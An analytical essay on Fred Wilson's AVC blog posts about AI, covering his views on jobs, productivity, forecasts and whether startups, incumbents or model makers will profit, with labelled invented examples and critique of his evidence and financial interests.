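# Fred Wilson's AVC posts on AI, jobs, productivity and who profits

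## Who is Fred Wilson, and what has he written about AI and the economy?

Fred Wilson is an American venture capitalist who has written the blog AVC since September 2003. That same year he and Brad Burnham founded Union Square Ventures (USV), a venture firm in New York. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Wilson began writing on AVC about how it and similar systems might affect jobs, schools, software companies and the markets that fund them. Most of the posts are short, and many start from something he encountered that week, such as a dinner with founders or a piece of code he couldn't follow. At New Year he writes about the whole industry. He does not offer an economic theory in these posts.

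### The investor and what he owns

In the 1990s, Wilson invested in internet companies through Flatiron Partners, a firm that did not survive the dot-com crash. The Slow Hunch, USV's own podcast, credits him and Burnham with backing Twitter, the craft marketplace Etsy, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Generalist, a business publication, reported that every USV fund ranked in the top quarter of funds of its age. Wilson has stayed closest to Etsy. In a 2023 AVC post, collected under *Posts from machine learning*, he wrote that he chaired its board and had been an investor and director since the mid-2000s.

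A venture firm invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, endowments and wealthy families commit capital to a fund as "limited partners". The firm's partners use it to buy minority stakes in startups, then wait for those startups to go public or be acquired. Funds have a ten-year life but often take much longer to sell everything, as Wilson noted in one of AVC's *Posts from VC & Technology*. The firm typically charges a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and keeps about a fifth of the profit, a share called carried interest. If a $200 million fund sells its stakes for $800 million, the profit, leaving fees aside, is $600 million, and the partners keep $120 million. Most startups return little, so a fund's result usually depends on one or two very large successes.

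Wilson therefore gains if AI startups do well, and gains most if one of USV's becomes very large. USV's *Obliterate, Don't Automate* describes three of the firm's AI startups: Doctronic, which offers patients an AI doctor; Isembard, which packages the know-how of running a precision factory into software; and Cofounder, which launches and manages businesses for its customers. USV has also announced investments in industrial robots and in a data platform for AI agents. The first three are application companies, which build products on AI models usually made by somebody else. Their shareholders would do badly if OpenAI and Google kept nearly all the profit.

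In 2015, as USV recounts, Wilson published a short post called "Don't Automate, Obliterate", after a 1990 *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Hammer. He and his partners had found that their best investments were in companies that did away with an existing market structure, while their weaker ones were in companies that sold software to make the old structure run faster. His colleagues now apply that rule to AI. They argue that the internet took power from media companies by making distribution cheap, and that AI will do the same to people and institutions whose power rests on expertise.

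Wilson also has a financial interest in web3, meaning internet services built on blockchains. In December 2022 and again in January 2024 he called AI and web3 "two sides of the same coin". He reasoned that machines able to imitate anyone will create a need for cryptographic proof of who made what, which web3 companies sell. A forecast that matches the forecaster's portfolio is weaker evidence than the same forecast from someone with no stake, though Wilson's argument may well be right and he is open about what he owns. Technology reporters have noticed this too. On Newcomer's podcast episode *2026 Predictions* (2026), one host called his forecasts "spicy, sometimes self interested", and another spoke of "wish casting", meaning forecasting what one would like to happen.

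### The blog and its readers

Wilson started AVC at the suggestion of Mena Trott, according to Refining VC, a newsletter on the venture business. They met in 2003, when her company had just launched the blogging service TypePad. He signed up, named the blog after his job ("a VC") and wrote nearly every day for years. Other venture firms later built their own blogs, podcasts and media teams.

Founders read AVC to learn how someone who might fund their company thinks. In USV's *Joining Union Square Ventures*, a founder of the podcasting startup Anchor says he learned a lot about building the company as a daily reader of the blog. USV turned Anchor down, and he joined the firm more than a decade later. Reaching founders is roughly how the blog helps USV, since Wilson sees them as a venture firm's customers: "The entrepreneur is the customer and the LP is the shareholder." Reporters read AVC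 for Wilson's forecasts. In his *Fortune* column *Is 2024 the year Web3 gets its ‘ChatGPT moment’?*, Roberts (2024) discussed the essay Wilson had posted on New Year's Day.

Wilson had stopped posting daily by the time ChatGPT appeared. He published 43 posts on avc.com in the twelve months from December 2022, according to the blog catalogue ooh.directory, whose figures may have gaps. Although his views on AI get quoted, he filed only seven posts from those months under "machine learning", and one of them is about shopping on Etsy.

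His posts are also scattered across several sites, because the blog moved. In May 2024, in one of AVC's *Posts from Weblogs*, Wilson explained that he had posted nothing new on avc.com since January 10 and did not plan to. He complained that the old site kept his posts in a closed database, that outside developers could not build on them, and that neither he nor his readers had an identity they could carry to other services. He had been trying alternatives since March 2021, first Mirror and then, from November 2023, Paragraph. Both platforms store posts on Arweave, a blockchain-based archive, where they should remain available even if no one keeps paying for hosting. The two platforms merged on the day he wrote. USV had invested in both, and USV (2024) announced its stake in Paragraph at the same time, so the firm partly owns the platform that now hosts the blog.

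### The posts in order

Wilson was interested in AI well before ChatGPT. He published *An AI First World* on AVC in 2016, a week after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that computing would evolve "from a mobile-first to an AI-first world". Wilson agreed, and wrote that AI was "the most important next big thing" and that he had been saying so for a few years. In the rest of the post, he mostly asks questions, such as whether people would stop carrying devices, whether computing would be available on demand, and whether voice would become the main way to use it.

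His readers pressed him on the economics. One asked how a couple of people in a rented office could take part in something that needed so many resources, and another said established companies had a huge advantage in data. In the thread, Wilson mentioned Clarifai, a USV investment that sold AI as a service to any developer. His readers were thus debating whether startups or giants would profit from AI six years before ChatGPT, when Wilson already had a financial stake in the startups' side.

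At the end of 2019 he returned to the subject in a review of the decade. He wrote that machine learning had become "table stakes for every tech company", and that this benefited the three big cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He also blamed automation for stagnant earnings in the lower and middle classes.

Wilson's own text is available for every post from ChatGPT's release to January 2024 except his forecast for 2023, which he described a year later. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 come from secondary sources. *Gazing Into the Crystal Ball* (Newcomer and Renbarger, 2025) listed five of the forecasts for 2025, and the podcast hosts debated a few favorites from those for 2026. Some of the 2023 dates are approximate.

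| Date | Post | Subject | Known from |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | "Sign Everything" | AI can fake a person's words and voice, so people should sign what they publish | AVC |
| January 2023 | "What Will Happen In 2023" | Forecast for the year, with ChatGPT missing | Wilson's later account on AVC |
| January 2023 | "Machine Learning and Schools" | Against New York City's ban on ChatGPT in schools | AVC |
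| Early 2023 | "The AI Assist" | ChatGPT helps him write code | AVC |
| Early 2023 | "What Does 'Native' Mean" | How to look for products that could not exist without AI | AVC |
| 2023 | "Etsy Lens" | Image search changes how he shops on Etsy | AVC |
| 2023 | "AIVC" | He declines a chatbot trained on his 9,059 posts | AVC |
| Spring 2023 | "AI Art" | AI as a tool for artists | AVC |
| 2023 | "Software That You Can't Shut Down" | AI on a blockchain, out of reach of a ban | AVC |
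| Second half of 2023 | "The New York Tech Sector" | AI among the sectors that will drive regional economies | AVC |
| December 31, 2023 | "What Happened In 2023" | AI goes mainstream and the startup downturn ends | AVC |
| January 1, 2024 | "What Will Happen In 2024" | Forecast of an "application era" for AI | AVC |
| January 2024 | "Empire AI" | Over $400 million for a computing center shared by New York's universities | AVC |
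| Around New Year 2025 | Forecasts for 2025 | Apple and Google to overtake ChatGPT, among others | Newcomer and Renbarger |
| Around New Year 2026 | Forecasts for 2026 | Smart glasses and a stock market peak, among others | Newcomer |

Since the move, Wilson has also written about how AI lowers the cost of starting a company. That post mainly criticizes the venture business for its habit of giving startups too much money.

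### The forecast that missed ChatGPT

Wilson likes to "bookend the New Year holiday with two posts". "What Happened" looks back at the past year, and "What Will Happen" follows a day later with predictions for the next. This helps readers check his judgment, because he grades his last forecast just before he makes a new one. His forecast for 2024 is an essay about broad trends, whereas the items that Newcomer and Renbarger list for 2025 are specific enough to score. Some, such as a hit housekeeping robot from Dyson named Judy, are odd enough that the two reporters weren't sure how many of the predictions he meant seriously.

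In "What Happened In 2023", Wilson admits that his forecast for that year, which closed with the advice to "buckle up, hang tough, and be smart", left out two things. He did not predict the March collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which held the deposits of many startups, although he and his partners had been discussing that possibility for several months. He also calls it "a big miss" that he left out ChatGPT, "the biggest new thing in tech", which had been available for about a month when he wrote the forecast.

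The miss is more surprising than he admits, because he knew about ChatGPT. In "Sign Everything", weeks before the forecast, he called the past year's advances in AI "mind-boggling" and repeated a founder's remark that ChatGPT had ended the school essay as a way of assessing students. He seems to have seen a problem for teachers and for online identity, but not yet an event that would move markets. He had been calling AI the next big thing since at least 2016 and still failed to recognize its arrival, which is a reason to read his forecasts as a record of his thinking and to be wary of their dates.

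A year later, Wilson argued that ChatGPT mattered so much because it let ordinary people see the power of AI for themselves. AI had been developing "in front of our very eyes" for the forty-odd years he had worked in technology, but it had lacked a consumer product that could do this. He compared ChatGPT to the Macintosh, the Netscape browser and the iPhone, each of which brought the public something specialists already had and set off a wave of new companies. ChatGPT also answered the questions he had asked in 2016 about what form an AI-first world would take, since it showed that the first mass product would be a box to type in.

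His account of how technologies spread is plausible, though he uses only successful examples and does not consider products with friendly interfaces that failed to catch on. The comparison also doesn't show who will make the money, since Apple still earns a fortune from the iPhone, while Netscape lost the browser market to Microsoft within a few years of opening it up.

In the same post, he claims that AI helped end the slump in technology and startups of 2022 and 2023. He writes that the slump ended when "two things came together": interest rates stopped rising, and people had a new "megatrend" to invest in. He dates the bottom to the bank failures of March 2023.

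Wilson had explained the slump and recovery differently five months earlier. In "How This Ends (Part Three)", from July 2023, he traced the slump to inflation after the pandemic, which had forced the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates and so burst a bubble in asset prices. The Nasdaq stock index had fallen from about 16,000 in November 2021 to about 10,500 at the end of 2022, and had since risen almost 40%. If he had to pick one cause of the recovery, he would say inflation and interest rates. The post doesn't mention AI. By December he was giving AI equal credit, but he gave no figures and didn't try to separate the two effects. Perhaps the second half of the year changed his mind. The December account is still an investor's reading of two things that happened at about the same time, and it can't show how much of the recovery was due to AI.

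Wilson's own industry, venture capital, had not recovered. The day after he declared the downturn over, he wrote in the companion post that limited partners had "taken a beating", that many large venture firms were shrinking or closing, and that new ones were struggling to raise money. He expected the adjustment to last at least through the first half of the decade.

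## Does Wilson expect AI to replace workers or to make them more productive?

Wilson mostly expects AI to make workers more productive, though he has never ruled out replacement, and several of his forecasts assume it. He made the case for productivity most directly in "The AI Assist", an AVC post from early 2023. He had started coding again and was using jQuery, a library of ready-made JavaScript code for web pages, without really understanding its commands. He asked ChatGPT about a piece of code and compared the explanation to having a comment on every line. Once he understood the code, he found it easy to modify.

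Wilson drew three conclusions from this. He granted that machines might replace human programmers. He thought they were certainly already making programmers more productive, and making coding much easier for people who do it badly. And he wrote that AI was "making things available that have been expensive and unobtainable for so many", in programming and in much else. He said he preferred this last "narrative", about access, though how he likes to think about AI isn't quite the same as what he expects to happen.

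Each conclusion needs different evidence. If AI is replacing programmers, their employment and pay should fall relative to jobs that AI affects less. The comparison matters because a slump in technology, like the one Wilson was writing in, cuts hiring with or without AI. To test productivity, a researcher would compare programmers who use AI with similar programmers who don't, and would count finished software that people use. Someone who writes twice as much code hasn't doubled their output if half of it is waiting for review. To test access, a researcher would check whether people outside the profession, such as a shop owner who could never afford custom software, now have some that works.

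Wilson, an investor who codes on the side, used ChatGPT to do something he would otherwise have struggled with. His experience is evidence that AI can make tasks more accessible to non-professionals. He had much less evidence about professional productivity, because he had just set up Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, and hadn't used it yet.

He also doesn't consider how access and replacement might be connected. Custom software is expensive largely because programmers' time is expensive, so making it cheap means paying for less of that time per program. Suppose programmers write 100 programs a year at ten hours each, and AI cuts the time to five hours. If customers still order 100 programs, half the work disappears. If they order 200, the programmers are as busy as before, and if they order 300, the programmers have 50% more work. But some customers will write the program themselves,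 as Wilson did, and those programs create no work for programmers. "The AI Assist" is consistent with any of these outcomes.

### Slide rules, paintbrushes and "ask Fred"

Wilson made a similar argument about education in "Machine Learning and Schools". New York City's Department of Education had banned ChatGPT from its networks and devices. Wilson understood the reaction but thought teachers should require students to use ChatGPT and have them compete to write the best essay with it. His father had given him a slide rule and told him that when calculators appeared, many educators wanted students to stick with slide rules. Eventually they accepted that calculators were better.

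Wilson's slide rule example shows people getting used to a new tool, but the comparison with ChatGPT is weaker than he suggests. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the student to work out what to calculate, while ChatGPT can do the whole assignment, including the thinking the teacher wanted the student to practice. His contest makes sense if some students are better than others at directing ChatGPT, and if employers will still pay for that skill later. He may be right about both, but the adoption of calculators isn't evidence for either.

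Wilson addressed replacement more directly in *AI Art*, an AVC post from spring 2023. People were saying that AI might replace artists, but he thought "the opposite is more likely to happen". He saw AI as a tool, "like a paintbrush or a camera, or a kiln", that artists would use to make work people loved. He mentioned Ian Cheng, whose computer simulations keep changing as they run, and Claire Silver, who had trained an image model on memories of an imaginary world. He had just bought one of Silver's pieces through Bright Moments, a USV portfolio company.

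These artists chose AI as their medium, and collectors buy their work because they made it. An illustrator who draws book covers to order is in a different position, since a publisher may not care who or what made the picture as long as it looks right. The camera is also an awkward example for Wilson, because photography gave some people a new art and profession but took portrait commissions away from painters.

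"AIVC", from 2023, considers whether AI might replace Wilson himself. A company had trained a language model on his blog and wanted to offer a chatbot called "ask Fred". He had no objection to the training, but he turned down the chatbot. He wrote that people who ask him something get his brain on the problem, and that the blog held a lot of what was in his brain but not all of it. He also didn't think an AI had his humanity, ego, empathy, love or hate. He allowed that this might change someday, but wrote, "I think we are a long way from that."

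His point about what he had left off the blog is the more practical objection, and technology could more easily overcome it, because a firm can record far more of what its partners say than they would ever publish. It is harder to settle whether an AI could have his empathy, but that may not matter much to a founder who only wants to know whether a pricing plan makes sense. A friend had tried a cruder version of this before 2020, training a model on Wilson's posts to produce a machine-written blog. Wilson found it "kind of amazing" and didn't expect to be out of a job anytime soon.

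### Who pays for cheaper services

Wilson was much gloomier about automation in the years before ChatGPT. In *The Limits of Capitalism*, which he seems to have written in late 2013, he described a future of driverless cars, drone deliveries and houses with 3D-printed concrete structures, and "a world where many jobs will not exist anymore". He pointed out that he and many of his readers were building the technology that would eliminate those jobs. Customers would save money by no longer paying drivers, delivery people and construction workers, who would struggle to pay for food and housing. He asked whether at least part of the savings should go to those workers.

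He returned to this theme in "What Happened In The 2010s", on the last day of 2019. He wrote that the decade's losers were lower-middle-class and middle-class people in rich countries, whose incomes had stagnated or fallen. He said this was "absolutely the result of technology automation" and that the trend would accelerate, but he didn't justify that certainty. He quoted figures from the news site Axios showing that the rich had captured 27% of global growth and that extreme poverty had halved. Neither shows how much automation contributed to holding down pay, compared with other causes such as foreign competition and weaker unions.

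The next day, in AVC's *What Will Happen In The 2020s* (2020), Wilson predicted that automation would keep cutting the cost of services, and that the fight over who gets the resulting "massive consumer surplus" would "define the politics of the 2020s". Economists use "consumer surplus" to mean the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they actually pay, but Wilson seems to mean the savings from automation more generally. He expected a new generation of leaders to become popular by experimenting with ways to redistribute wealth and income.

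Wilson's gloomy and cheerful posts are more consistent than they look. Both start from the idea that technology makes expensive things cheap. In 2023 he wrote about the people who could now have those things, and in 2013 he had also written about the people who used to be paid to provide them. Higher productivity also doesn't have to mean higher pay. A programmer can finish twice as much work for the same salary while the employer or its customers keep the gain, which is close to what Wilson thought had happened to the middle class in the 2010s.

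The amount of attention Wilson gave to workers who lose out changed. In "Sign Everything", from December 2022, he wrote about machines that "increasingly do the work that humans used to do", but went on to discuss how people would prove their identity, not how they would earn a living. In "Software That You Can't Shut Down", from 2023, he imagined an AI that teaches children to read better than humans can, and a government that bans it because it thinks humans should do the teaching. Wilson sides with the AI. He made up the story to explain why software on a blockchain is hard to ban, so it isn't a considered view of teaching, but it doesn't mention the teachers who would lose their jobs.

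These 2023 posts on AI and work also leave out wages, the cost of retraining and what displaced workers should live on. Wilson had considered that last problem earlier, because his partner Albert Wenger was writing about a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. In AVC's *The Basic Income Guarantee*, Wilson said he had no formed opinion. He believed that welfare had worked badly in the twentieth century and was nervous about paying people not to work, but he thought the idea worth discussing if low-skilled jobs were going to vanish. He had been blunter in *The Limits of Capitalism*, where he wrote that "people need to work" because their self-worth depends on it. That is also a reason to worry about automation, since a basic income would replace displaced workers' wages without giving them work.

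His colleagues have discussed policy in more detail. USV's *Universal Basic Income* is a speech one of the firm's partners gave at a New York University labor conference on AI and automation. He said that, as a venture investor, he backs companies that automate tasks, including medical diagnosis. People at the firm were still debating the issue in March 2026. USV's *Modeling The AGI Economy* (2026) starts from a debate about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The pessimists in that debate expect extreme concentration of wealth and a permanent class of people with no meaningful economic role.

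### Forecasts of machines doing human work

In his New Year forecasts for 2025, as Newcomer and Renbarger reported, Wilson predicted that Waymo's driverless taxis would pass Uber in rides taken in San Francisco and Los Angeles by the end of the year. He also expected Dyson to sell millions of housekeeping robots and an AI-produced animated feature to get an Oscar nomination. *25 Predictions for 2025* (2025), published in Digital Native, a newsletter by the founder of a fund for young companies, credited Wilson with the Waymo idea and thought he was right. Waymo had already drawn level with Lyft in San Francisco. But the newsletter's own forecast was more modest, predicting a rough tie with Uber in the Bay Area by December.

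Waymo has grown. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that it now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco and clearly leads the American market. He adds that this is tiny compared with the number of cars in the city, and that his own Waymo dropped him at the wrong place after more than 20 minutes with customer support. He doesn't count rides, so we can't use his account to compare Waymo with Uber. According to Donnelly, who blogs about cities and real estate, Wilson later summed up self-driving cars with William Gibson's line that the future is already here but "not very evenly distributed". This is a much weaker claim than saying that Waymo had overtaken Uber in two large cities.

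Wilson was wrong about the robot. That October, *I can't believe I'm saying this but I think humanoid robots might…* (O'Malley, 2025) described the 1X Neo, a new $20,000 machine that its maker was calling the world's first humanoid domestic robot. A market that new could not have included a Dyson hit selling in the millions. Wilson may have been joking, since he had named the robot Judy, which is also the name of the daughter in *The Jetsons*, the 1960s cartoon about a family of the future with a robot maid called Rosie. In AVC's *The Jetsons*, which seems to date from 2018, he wrote that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa might be able to do everything Rosie did "maybe in a decade or so", and that we might all have robot bosses eventually.

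Wilson's film forecast also failed, as no AI-produced feature was among the animated films nominated in January 2026. Digital Native's *25 Predictions for 2025 Part II* (2025) had called his idea "a tad too soon" and suggested that Pixar might release a short film made with AI instead. Digital Native's *Grading Our 2025 Predictions* (2025) marked that milder forecast wrong as well.

For 2026, Wilson predicted that an AI-generated song would be nominated for Song of the Year at the 2027 Grammys. The hosts of the Newcomer podcast thought he had "the right idea, wrong prediction". AI songs had already appeared on the charts, and the hosts could imagine one reaching number one, but they couldn't imagine the Recording Academy, which runs the awards, honoring a technology that many musicians see as a threat. Listeners can make a song a hit without knowing or caring how it was made, but people in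 the music business choose the nominees. Like his earlier forecast about the Oscars, this one therefore depends at least as much on what people in the industry will accept as on what AI can do.

These forecasts also fit poorly with "AI Art", which describes artists using AI as they would use a brush. An "AI-generated" song or an "AI-produced" film suggests that the machine did most of the work. The dates seem to be the weakest part of Wilson's forecasts. Brooks argues that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and most of the 2025 forecasts needed scale within a year. Wilson knows this problem, since he opened his forecast for the 2020s with a favorite quotation, usually credited to Bill Gates, to the effect that people expect too much change from the next year and too little from the next ten.

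### Productivity at USV and in the wider economy

For years economists saw AI in wide use but found no sign of it in the productivity statistics, as Robert Solow had with computers in the 1980s. Exponential View (2026), a technology newsletter, presented early 2026 as the turning point. It quoted the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity was growing by about 2.7%, and noted that revised official data showed strong economic growth with less labor.

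That supports the expectation that AI will raise productivity, but it doesn't show whether Wilson's preferred story is right. Labor productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it grows by 2.7% if output rises 2.7% and hours stay the same, and by about 2.7% if output rises 1.7% and hours fall 1%. In the second case, some people have lost their jobs or some of their hours. "Less labor" points a little toward the second case, but a national total can't show which jobs lost the hours or whether AI was the reason. To find out, one would have to follow employment in the occupations that use AI most.

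Wilson's own firm, USV, is a smaller and in some ways clearer example. USV says it roughly doubled the size of its team in a year without hiring more people, by building AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely by themselves. The agents research companies, review legal documents, write code and maintain databases. USV reported this in a post about Tasklet, the platform it built the agents on, so it had a reason to describe the results favorably. Counting agents as team members also doesn't measure how much useful work they do.

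Some of that work had not been getting done. USV says that when its partners met to discuss a company, they would open the company's page in their shared notes and find it empty or out of date. The firm wanted agents that would save every mention of a company, person or idea from meetings, emails and calendar invitations, without anyone typing it in. These agents don't take a record-keeper's job, because no one was reliably keeping the records. This is close to Wilson's idea of access, since the firm gets something it hadn't been willing to spend people's time on. Reviewing legal documents is different, because lawyers and paralegals normally charge for it.

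USV's investment strategy leans further toward replacement. The firm says it is most interested in products that do the work themselves and are sold directly to the patient or client. In law, these products do the legal work, whereas older tools helped lawyers research and draft. USV's example in medicine is Doctronic's AI doctor. This is the view of Wilson's colleagues, and he may not share all of it. An AI doctor doesn't make human doctors more productive, but it fits Wilson's preference for access because patients who couldn't afford a doctor might now get care.

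*Fred Wilson on 40 Years in Venture* (USV, 2026), an April podcast episode with his partner Michael Mignano, applies the question to Wilson's own job. In its blurb, the firm promises to explain how it built agents that are "starting to replace its own partners", and one segment is about whether venture capitalists are building themselves out of a job. That is promotional copy and may overstate what Wilson thinks. But it is a striking thing for his firm to advertise three years after he turned down "ask Fred", and the agents save what partners say in meetings and emails, which is some of what he had said was missing from the blog. The partners also have less to lose than most workers, because they own the firm and can still collect their share of the profits if agents take over their work, while a paralegal replaced by the same agents loses a salary.

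## Does Wilson expect model makers, incumbents or startups to profit most from AI?

Wilson favors startups that build products on AI models, but he has never said who will earn the most from AI. He has also predicted wins for incumbents, or established companies. He made his main case for startups in his New Year's Day forecast on AVC, *What Will Happen In 2024* (2024).

Wilson began with the models available to developers by the end of 2023. Model makers ran large models in the cloud and offered APIs, which let other companies' software send requests to a model and get answers, usually for a fee. Anyone could also download the weights of open models and run them, and Wilson thought these models could "in many cases" outperform the closed ones. A startup could therefore build an AI product without training a model. Wilson concluded that AI was entering its "application era", as the web had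 after the browser and mobile had after the iPhone. He expected new applications to "start to move the focus and the conversation up the stack", from the underlying models to the products people use.

That is a forecast about attention, and money may not follow. Suppose a startup sells AI bookkeeping for $30 a month and pays a model maker $20 of it. The startup may get the attention while the model maker collects two-thirds of the revenue. If an open model can do the work for $5, the startup has $25 left for its other costs and its profit. But a rival can use the same model and charge $15, and the startup will have to match that price unless its customers have a reason to stay, such as years of records they don't want to move. So for profit to shift from model makers to application companies, models have to be cheap and interchangeable, applications have to be hard to copy, and model makers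 have to stay out of markets like bookkeeping or compete poorly in them. Wilson gives a reason to expect only the first of these conditions, that models will be cheap and interchangeable.

His two comparisons suggest different outcomes for model makers, since Apple prospered from the iPhone while Netscape lost the browser market, and Wilson doesn't say which company a model maker resembles. He had already used the comparison in AVC's *Pay Attention To The Package* (2018), where he wrote that AI began to affect daily life once companies packaged it inside web and mobile apps and, increasingly, cars. By that account, AI was in applications years before he announced the era of applications, and much of it had gone into products people already used, which helps incumbents.

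### Which startups to look for

In the AVC post *What Does "Native" Mean* (2023), Wilson suggests a way to find native applications, meaning products that could not have existed before a given technology. He took it from his partner Albert Wenger, who in 2009 listed the "primitives", or basic new capabilities, that smartphones gave developers: location, proximity, touch, audio input and video input. Wenger expected native applications to combine them. Wilson recommends doing the same for AI but doesn't list its primitives. Some months later, his colleagues at USV addressed his question about native applications in a post called "Hallucinations as a feature, not a bug". Hallucinations are things a language model makes up.

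The method is more useful for coming up with products than for choosing investments, because every competitor gets the new primitives at about the same time.

AVC's *Don't Automate, Obliterate* (2015) comes closer to explaining who profits. USV's investors had discussed why the internet had disrupted only a few large industries in twenty years. The firm had done best with companies that replaced the old way of working instead of automating it. Wilson added that established companies resist new processes and ask to have their old ones automated, so he advised founders to find "a back door into the industry". If he is right, incumbents will tend to buy the less valuable kind of AI and leave the more valuable kind to startups.

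When a reader asked whether Uber was the poster child of automation, Wilson replied that it was the poster child of obliteration. But at the end of 2019 he wrote on AVC that Uber had still not proven it could build a profitable business. Uber eventually did, but for more than a decade the new workflow benefited its passengers much more than its finances.

The same could happen with AI. Doctronic uses Wilson's back door. According to USV, its AI doctor reaches patients directly through their phones and can legally write prescriptions, starting in Utah. But if patients gain power over medicine this way, they may also get most of the financial benefit, through lower prices. Doctronic will profit only if it can still charge more than its service costs to run once other companies offer AI doctors too.

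### What incumbents can do

In his forecast for 2024, Wilson expected "legacy applications" to adopt AI, both to improve and to keep up with new competitors, but he didn't say which side would win. The maker of an older bookkeeping program already has customers and their records, so adding AI may be easier for it than finding customers is for a startup. But by February 2026, investors had marked down older software companies so sharply that Newcomer's *Jeremy Levine on AI Hype, Market Cycles & Playing the Long Game* (2026) discussed the "SaaS apocalypse" (SaaS is software that customers rent by subscription). The lower share prices reflected investors' fears, and customers may have stayed.

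Wilson was more optimistic about the largest incumbents. According to Newcomer and Renbarger, he predicted that Apple and Google would use their market power to pass ChatGPT in consumer AI prompts by the end of 2025. He had written in 2019 that the two companies held a duopoly in mobile operating systems. Owning the operating system lets them offer an assistant to people who would never look for one.

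This is partly compatible with his hopes for startups. If Google took consumers away from OpenAI, a bookkeeping startup could still buy its model from whichever company charged less. But a company that can use its phones to beat ChatGPT can also use them to beat a travel app or a language tutor, and a startup with a few thousand customers has more reason to worry about that than OpenAI does. Google is also a model maker, so a win for Google would be a win for both incumbents and model makers.

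ChatGPT had a large lead when Wilson made the forecast. The technology newsletter Platformer's *15 predictions for 2025* put it above 300 million weekly users, and the venture firm Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* called OpenAI's brand the strongest in AI. The venture investor Tunguz (2025), in *Scoring 2025's Predictions*, later described Google as dominant after the release of its Gemini 3 model. But a better model doesn't automatically get more use, and in January 2026 the hosts of the Newcomer podcast still regarded OpenAI's huge consumer business as its advantage over Anthropic. The companies don't publish comparable counts of prompts. Wilson may have been right if a Google search that produces an AI summary counts as a prompt, but he was probably wrong if he meant conversations with an assistant.

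### Cheaper startups and bigger checks

In the 2025 post "Drinking From A Firehose", Wilson says founders can lose much of what AI saves them. AI has made companies cheaper than ever to start and build. Yet investors, he writes, offer every breakout company about ten times the money it needs, and most founders take it. He was responding to the investor Yoni Rechtman, who blamed oversized funds. Small investments make little difference to a fund with billions to invest, so it looks for companies that will accept large ones.

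The invented example below shows the cost to a founder. The founder owns 80% of a company and early investors own 20%. The company needs $5 million, but new investors offer $50 million at a much higher valuation. Whichever amount it raises, the company spends the money and later sells for $150 million. As is usual, the new investors can either take their money back before anyone else gets paid or take their percentage of the sale, whichever is worth more.

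| Invented example | Raises $5 million | Raises $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value before the investment | $45 million | $150 million |
| New investors' stake | 10% | 25% |
| Founder's stake | 72% | 60% |
| Early investors' stake | 18% | 15% |
| New investors receive from the sale | $15 million | $50 million |
| Founder receives | $108 million | $80 million |
| Early investors receive | $27 million | $20 million |

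The founder ends up $28 million worse off, even though the second group of investors valued the company more than three times as highly as the first. To break even, the founder would need the extra money to raise the sale price to $185 million. That might well happen at a model maker, which can spend almost any sum on computing power, but it is less likely at a small application company that needed $5 million. Wilson had already judged, in his review of the 2010s, that using capital as a "moat", or barrier to competitors, had mostly failed.

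Early investors, often including USV, lose too. USV describes its approach as "small fund, thesis driven, high conviction, and low velocity", so Wilson's complaint about oversized funds is also a criticism of its competitors. He thinks more founders will refuse the money and grow on what customers pay them, and he hopes this becomes fashionable. Those founders would keep more of AI's gains, but some wouldn't need USV's investment, so this conclusion is less favorable to his firm.

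### Writers, universities and New York

Wilson has changed his emphasis on whether model makers owe anything to the people whose writing they use. In "AIVC", in AVC's *Posts from May 2023* (2023), he was happy for anyone to train AI on his blog. He had put a Creative Commons license on it at the start, and asked only for attribution and a link to the original post. Eight months later, in his forecast for 2024, he asked whether he should get some of the $1.5 billion or more that OpenAI had taken in during 2023, since he had written more than 9,000 posts, and whether he would need to join *The New York Times* and other publishers in suing for it. He left both questions open. He expected years of litigation and regulation before anyone knew the right business model, but thought investment would continue in the meantime.

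One could reconcile the two posts by noting that chatbots often use what they learned from a writer without meeting Wilson's condition of credit or a link, but he doesn't make that argument. The payments might disappoint him too. If OpenAI had divided a tenth of that revenue, $150 million, equally among a billion documents (both the share and the number of documents are invented), each would have earned 15 cents and Wilson's 9,059 posts about $1,360. A newspaper with millions of articles could earn a useful amount this way, but very few bloggers could.

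A writer can also build something with the archive. By October 2024, USV had a chatbot called the Librarian, trained on everything the firm had published, according to a guest in Every's *Transcript of ‘How Union Square Ventures Built an AI Brain’* (2024). Wilson had turned down an outside company's "ask Fred", but his firm made something similar for itself.

In the summer of 2023 Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg, persuaded Wilson that academics lacked the AI computing infrastructure that big technology companies had. Secunda proposed a shared facility in upstate New York, which became Empire AI. The state is contributing $275 million of the more than $400 million committed over ten years, and universities and philanthropists are contributing the rest. Wilson welcomed Empire AI on AVC in January 2024, writing that academic institutions should be "on equal footing" with large companies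 and that he expected other states to follow.

Empire AI can't literally provide equal footing. SpaceX, which now owns the model maker xAI, spent $16 billion on AI in one quarter of 2026, according to figures from Tunguz. That is about forty times Empire AI's budget for the decade. The center could still be worth having, because researchers can learn a lot from studying an open model without paying to train the largest one.

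Wilson also expects New York to gain. A 2023 *New York Times* article suggested that technology would stop driving the city's growth, which Wilson called "laughable" in AVC's *The New York Tech Sector* (2023). He accepted that technology firms were renting less office space but blamed remote work. He wrote that AI, renewable energy and web3 would power many regional economies and that New York would benefit significantly. The newsletter Jesse's Letter cites a later report by Tech:NYC and the Center for an Urban Future that credits technology with about 14% of the city's job growth over a decade. That supports his view of technology in general, but most of the decade came before ChatGPT.

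Wilson cited a headline that put more than half of the top 50 AI companies in the San Francisco Bay Area and about 10% in New York. He thought the number of ordinary technology workers in New York was roughly flat, while top talent had "massively increased". A boom like that could make some New Yorkers very rich without creating many jobs.

### Who was making money by late 2026

Application companies did appear in 2024, as Wilson had forecast. Gao, a venture investor, counted at least 47 with yearly revenue above $25 million in *AI-Native Applications*, a paper from around the end of that year. Together they must have taken in at least $1.2 billion, compared with the $3.6 billion or more that Sequoia Capital reported for OpenAI. The application companies would have paid some of their revenue to model makers as fees.

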